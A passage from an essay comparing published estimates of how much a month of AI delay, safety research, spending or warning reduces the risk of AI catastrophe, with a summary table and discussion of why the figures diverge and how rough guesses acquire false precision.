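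Time also can't account for all 68 points. Plans D and E differ in effort, not lead time, and Plan A has international cooperation and far more investment as well as its ten years. So 0.57 is probably too high an estimate of the average value of time alone.

### Risk by arrival date

In September 2022, Eli Lifland asked forecasters how the risk from AI depends on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. His own answer (elifland, 2022, *Forecasting thread*) gave a risk for each of five arrival periods. The last column of the table shows the fall in risk from one period to the next, divided by the number of months between their midpoints.

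| AGI arrives | Chance of arriving then | Risk of catastrophe | Fall per month since previous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | – |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 0.11 points |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 0.06 points |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 0.03 points |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | No midpoint |

Moving Lifland's whole arrival forecast one month later, while keeping the risk for each period, lowers the overall risk by about 0.03 points.

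These slopes are small partly because Lifland expected delay to have mixed effects. He divided his 50 percent chance of success into three scenarios. In the first (10 percentage points), alignment turns out to be fairly easy, so the arrival date of AI hardly matters. In the second (20 points), hard technical work succeeds without much help from governments. More time would probably help in this scenario, although a later arrival might leave less time to work with strong models. In the third (20 points), coordination slows AI down while researchers study systems that are useful but not yet too dangerous. Lifland wasn't sure whether delay would help at all in this scenario, because the companies leading by then might not care about alignment.

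His figures are for AGI arriving later for any reason, without holding anything else fixed. They also concern delay before takeoff, when researchers can study only weaker models.

### One point per year

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* estimates one percentage point per year, or 0.08 points per month. Its author, Stephen McAleese, reasoned that the risk might be 90 percent or more if nobody had ever worked on alignment. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* gives 10 percent for this century, which allows for a serious effort. Alignment research in 2022 was somewhere between no effort and a serious one, so McAleese chose 50 percent as the risk if superintelligence were created that year.

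McAleese guessed that risk would fall in roughly a straight line, with diminishing returns slowing the fall and a growing field and more relevant models to study speeding it up. McAleese adds that the *average* rate is linear even if progress is not, which is true but doesn't show how much any particular month is worth. If most of the progress comes in the last five years, a month at the beginning is worth much less than 0.08 points.

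The paper treats a year of delay as a year of research, so the figure applies equally to both.

### A month of money

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, ask how quickly donors should spend. They model a single funder who controls all the money committed to AI safety, about $4 billion in their estimate. The funder buys research and influence over AI developers, with diminishing returns to both. The two combine into a level of preparedness, and the chance that AGI goes well is an S-shaped function of that level. The funder tries to maximize:

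U = ∫ Q(t) · p(t) · e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the chance of success if it arrives then, and d is a discount rate of 2 percent a year, mainly to account for other catastrophes. In the fixed-work model, Q(t) would be the chance that researchers have finished by time t. Cook and Corlouer's version is more general because it allows partial preparation to help.

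With the full budget, U is 0.317. Increasing the budget by 10 percent raises U to 0.332, and halving it lowers U to 0.219. Ignoring the discount, an extra $400 million adds about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of success. In an intermediate scenario, the best plan spends about 12 percent of the capital each year, or 1 percent a month. A month of spending at that rate adds 0.15 points. At 3 percent a year, about the most donors were spending at the time, a month adds 0.04 points.

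This calculation holds the arrival date fixed, so it measures the effect of research and influence rather than delay. It also assumes that the work could make a difference. Cook and Corlouer tell users to leave out worlds where AGI goes well or badly whatever anyone does, because such worlds don't change the best spending schedule. But including them lowers the value of a month, from 0.15 points to about 0.07 if they have a 50% probability.

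In a second result, U is 36 percent higher than without a warning if the funder learns that AGI is exactly six months away and spends a tenth of the remaining money in that time. With a year's warning and a fifth of the money, U is 56 percent higher. From a base of 0.317, these gains are 11 and 18 percentage points, or 1.9 and 1.5 points per month of warning. The equations add what the funder gains during the warning period to the research and influence that exist when it begins, so these figures combine the effects of extra time, certainty about the date and emergency spending.

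### What a career is worth

People deciding whether to work in AI safety have made estimates that also imply a monthly value for the field. The simplest is *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a LessWrong post from April 2026. In its median case, five years of work by the entire field has a 50 percent chance of reducing extinction risk by 5 percent. The post multiplies this reduction directly by the years of human life at stake, so the 5 percent must be percentage points. The expected reduction is 2.5 points in 60 months, or about 0.04 points per month.

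The post's deliberate underestimate assumes that twenty years of work has a 1 percent chance of reducing the risk by 1 percent. This comes to 0.00004 points per month, a thousand times less. A researcher saves a life with about five minutes of work in the median case and about a year in the underestimate. The post omits a planned overestimate, in which everyone lives until the heat death of the universe, because the number of life-years was too large for the calculator.

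An earlier estimate in *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (Taylor, 2022) starts from a 10 percent chance that alignment researchers avert a disaster that would otherwise happen. Spread over 20 years, that is 0.04 percentage points per month if misalignment is certain without their work, and proportionally less if it isn't. Taylor divided the total by the number of researchers to estimate one researcher's contribution.

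A commenter objected that this figure is the average contribution, but someone choosing a career needs the marginal one. A field of 500 people would have much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of total work, starting at 100 researcher-years, then at 15,000 researcher-years the next researcher-year adds only a fifth as much as the average one. Taylor accepted the point and added a correction to the spreadsheet. The 0.04 from the April 2026 post is also an average, and the same adjustment would reduce it to about 0.01.

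The commenter suggested thinking in doublings, with each doubling of total effort reducing the risk by some fixed percentage. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, built a calculator on this idea. By default, each doubling lowers the risk by 5 percent of its current value. The field has about 1,100 people and a total of roughly 15,000 researcher-years. An extra month of work by everyone adds 92 researcher-years, which is 0.6 percent of the total, or 0.0088 of a doubling. If the risk is 25 percent, the month removes:

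25 × (1 − 0.95^0.0088) = 0.011 points

For a student graduating in 2029, Hazem assumes 3.6 working years before AGI arrives. Because new researchers are less productive than experienced ones, Hazem treats these as 1.7 years of average work. Hazem then counts only 30 percent of that work, assuming someone equally good would have done the rest. With a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, the career has about a 1 in 1.6 million chance of preventing one. Even this small chance can be worth a lot, because Hazem counts about 90 billion people, most of them not yet born.

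### The figures together

The table puts these estimates beside those from earlier sections. It leaves out the deliberate underestimate and the illustrative yearly rates in Bostrom's model.

| Estimate | Points per month | Which month | Research or delay | What else matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation from the 2022 survey | 0.008 | Before AGI | Delay | AI goes catastrophically wrong only about a tenth of the time |
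| Hazem, with 25% risk | 0.01 | Now | Research by the whole field | Arrival date fixed |
| Benson-Tilsen | 0.03–0.04 | Start of a plan lasting about 40 years | Research | Ruin certain without the plan |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, median case | 0.04 | Next five years | Research by the whole field | An average, not a marginal value |
| elifland | 0.06 | Late 2020s to mid-2030s | Delay | Nothing held fixed |
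| *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* | 0.08 | Any month for 50 years | Either | Risk falls in a straight line |
| Cook and Corlouer, spending | 0.15 | Now | Research and influence | Arrival date fixed |
| Greenblatt | 0.57 | Around takeoff | Delay | More effort and cooperation |
| Cook and Corlouer, warning | 1.5–1.9 | Last 6 to 12 months | Warning | Emergency spending |
| Gan, companies racing | 2.2 | Takeoff | Delay | Longer exposure to dangerous models |
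| AI Futures Project | 2.9 | Takeoff | Delay | Outside risk assessors |
| Gan, extra knowledge | 3.0 | Start of takeoff | Research | Speed of AI fixed |

Most of the figures lie between 0.03 and 3 points. Both of Gan's figures come from the AI Futures Project's example, so the table's twelve rows contain fewer than twelve independent estimates.

### Why the figures differ

Every figure below 0.2 points is for a month before takeoff, and every figure above 0.5 points is for a month during takeoff or the last stretch before AGI. The timing of the month therefore seems to matter more than who made the estimate. Lifland is a member of the AI Futures Project, yet his 2022 answer and the group's 2026 example differ by a factor of about 50.

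One reason is that researchers will get more done in a month of takeoff. If their pace by then is 16 times today's, as in the earlier example of yearly doubling, three points per month equals 0.19 points for a month of work at today's pace. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* argues for slowing down late on similar grounds, but unlike Gan, it assumes that the risk stays fairly low until AI is just capable enough to take over the safety work.

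The value of a month of research also depends on how widely a forecast spreads AGI's arrival date. In 2022, Lifland gave AGI a 28 percent chance of arriving in the 2030s, or 0.23 percentage points per month, and no other period had a higher monthly chance. In the fixed-work model with independent dates, that figure is the ceiling on the value of a month of research. The group's latest forecast for AI that surpasses top experts raises the ceiling to between 2.7 and 5 points, or 12 to 21 times as much. So the value of a month could have risen more than tenfold even if Lifland's view of how hard alignment is had not changed.

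These two explanations overlap, so multiplying them would be wrong. Once takeoff has begun, the arrival date is probably no more than a few years away, and a month then differs from a month today partly because the forecast is narrow.

The assumed starting risk explains more of the difference between figures lower in the table than at the top, where Greenblatt, Gan and the AI Futures Project all start from 75 percent. Hazem's figure, for example, would triple to 0.03 if the starting risk were 75 percent instead of 25.

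The high figures reflect better institutions as well as extra time. If extra time accounts for only half of the benefit, Gan's figure falls from 3.0 points to 1.5. Institutions can determine whether a delay helps at all, and Bostrom warns that a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

Two of these adjustments bring the ends of the table close together. Halving 3 points to remove the effect of better institutions, then dividing by 16 to allow for today's slower pace, gives 0.09 points, close to McAleese's 0.08 and Lifland's 0.06. The match is partly luck, because the half and the 16 are both illustrative. But it means that people can publish figures thirty or fifty times apart without disagreeing much about alignment.

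### Comparing scenarios is not measuring an effect

The difference in risk between two scenarios doesn't show how much the risk would change if someone turned one into the other. Suppose AGI can be built in two ways, one with a 70 percent risk and the other with a 40 percent risk, whenever it arrives. If two thirds of early arrivals are of the riskier kind, the average risk for early arrival is 60 percent. If half of later arrivals are, the average for later arrival is 55 percent. These averages match Lifland's figures for the late 2020s and the 2030s, but in this example delaying AGI wouldn't lower the risk.

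Lifland's reasons are mostly causal, such as having more time for technical work and for building up the field, so his slope probably isn't all correlation. But he also expected longer timelines to be associated with more warning shots, smaller accidents that alert people to the danger, and a deliberate delay might not produce any. A forecaster could avoid this confusion by estimating how much the risk would change if a particular policy made AGI arrive a year later.

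Greenblatt's plans describe things people could do, so comparing their risk figures gives some evidence about cause and effect, but the plans differ in several ways at once. To isolate the value of time, Greenblatt would have to estimate the risk under Plan C with the same company, staff and computing power, but one more month of lead.

Safety research might even increase the risk. In comments under Hazem's post, Michael Dickens argues that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the hard part of working on AI is making sure the effect is positive. Hazem suggested allowing a 10 percent chance that safety research backfires. If backfiring would do as much harm as the research otherwise does good, this lowers the expected benefit by a fifth. More generally, a chance q of backfiring multiplies the benefit by 1 − 2q, which leaves two fifths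 of it at 30 percent and none at 50 percent.

### Guesses and false precision

All of these inputs are acknowledged guesses. Cook and Corlouer's model has about 40 parameters, and Cook reports spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it hardly accounts for research funded by others. The April 2026 post says its numbers have "gigantic error bars".

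A guess can also start to look like evidence when someone else reuses it. In 2022, the commenter on Taylor's post wrote that the results would be similar but a bit smaller *if* doubling effort reduced risk by 5 to 10 percent. By 2026, 5 percent was the default in Hazem's calculator. Hazem acknowledges that nobody has measured this figure, and that it almost entirely determines whether the whole field lowers the risk by 0.03 points or by 3.

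McAleese argues that a very rough estimate is good enough because existential risks differ by several orders of magnitude. This holds for the steady risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage, which the paper puts at 0.003 points per year, about 300 times less than alignment research removes. Even if the estimate for alignment research were ten times too high, delay would still be better than hurrying to avoid those risks. But the paper also puts the risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies at about 8 percent this century, or roughly 0.1 points per year if spread evenly. The argument fails for this comparison, the closest one, because a tenfold error would make the two sides equal.

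A precise result can also rest on a simple mistake. Hazem's post concluded that a career in AI safety does as much good as donating $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended global health charities. The calculation used a 0.75 percent chance of AI catastrophe, which Hazem attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. Almost six weeks later, a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group had actually estimated 25 percent, and that a timeline forecast cited in the post didn't exist. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and had probably not checked the number. At 0.75 percent, a month of work by the whole field removes 0.0003 points of catastrophe risk instead of 0.011. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply.

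Yet the mistake was easy to correct because the post showed every input instead of only claiming that safety careers are "extremely valuable". The forecaster could see which number was wrong, put the right one into the spreadsheet and compare the result with an independent estimate, which was in roughly the same range.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents another model of when donors should spend, and says that it is wrong but "might still be correct in the ways that matter". Both this model and Cook and Corlouer's suggest that donors should spend faster if AGI is coming soon, but one never recommends more than 5 percent a year, even with aggressive timelines, while the other recommends up to 35 percent. The direction of this advice seems fairly trustworthy, but not the amount. Likewise, the monthly figures are probably better evidence that a month of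 takeoff is worth more than a month today than evidence of how many points either is worth.

Even rough numbers can show that someone's beliefs are inconsistent. Lifland checked his own forecast by multiplying the risk for each period by the chance that AGI arrives then, and adding up the results. The total was 50.45 percent, close to the 50 percent he had started from. Hazem proposes using one calculator for both AI and pandemics. With separate calculators, someone could assume that other dangers are much greater than AI when evaluating AI safety, then assume that other dangers are much greater than pandemics when evaluating biosecurity. In a shared calculator, each risk is part of the background for the other, so the two assumptions can't both be true.

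A monthly figure can also be checked against the total risk. If someone puts the risk at 25 percent and says each month of research removes 3 percentage points, research at that rate would remove all the risk in less than nine months. If they also expect AGI in five years and still think the risk will be 25 percent when it arrives, they have to change at least one of the three numbers or explain why research will soon become much less productive.
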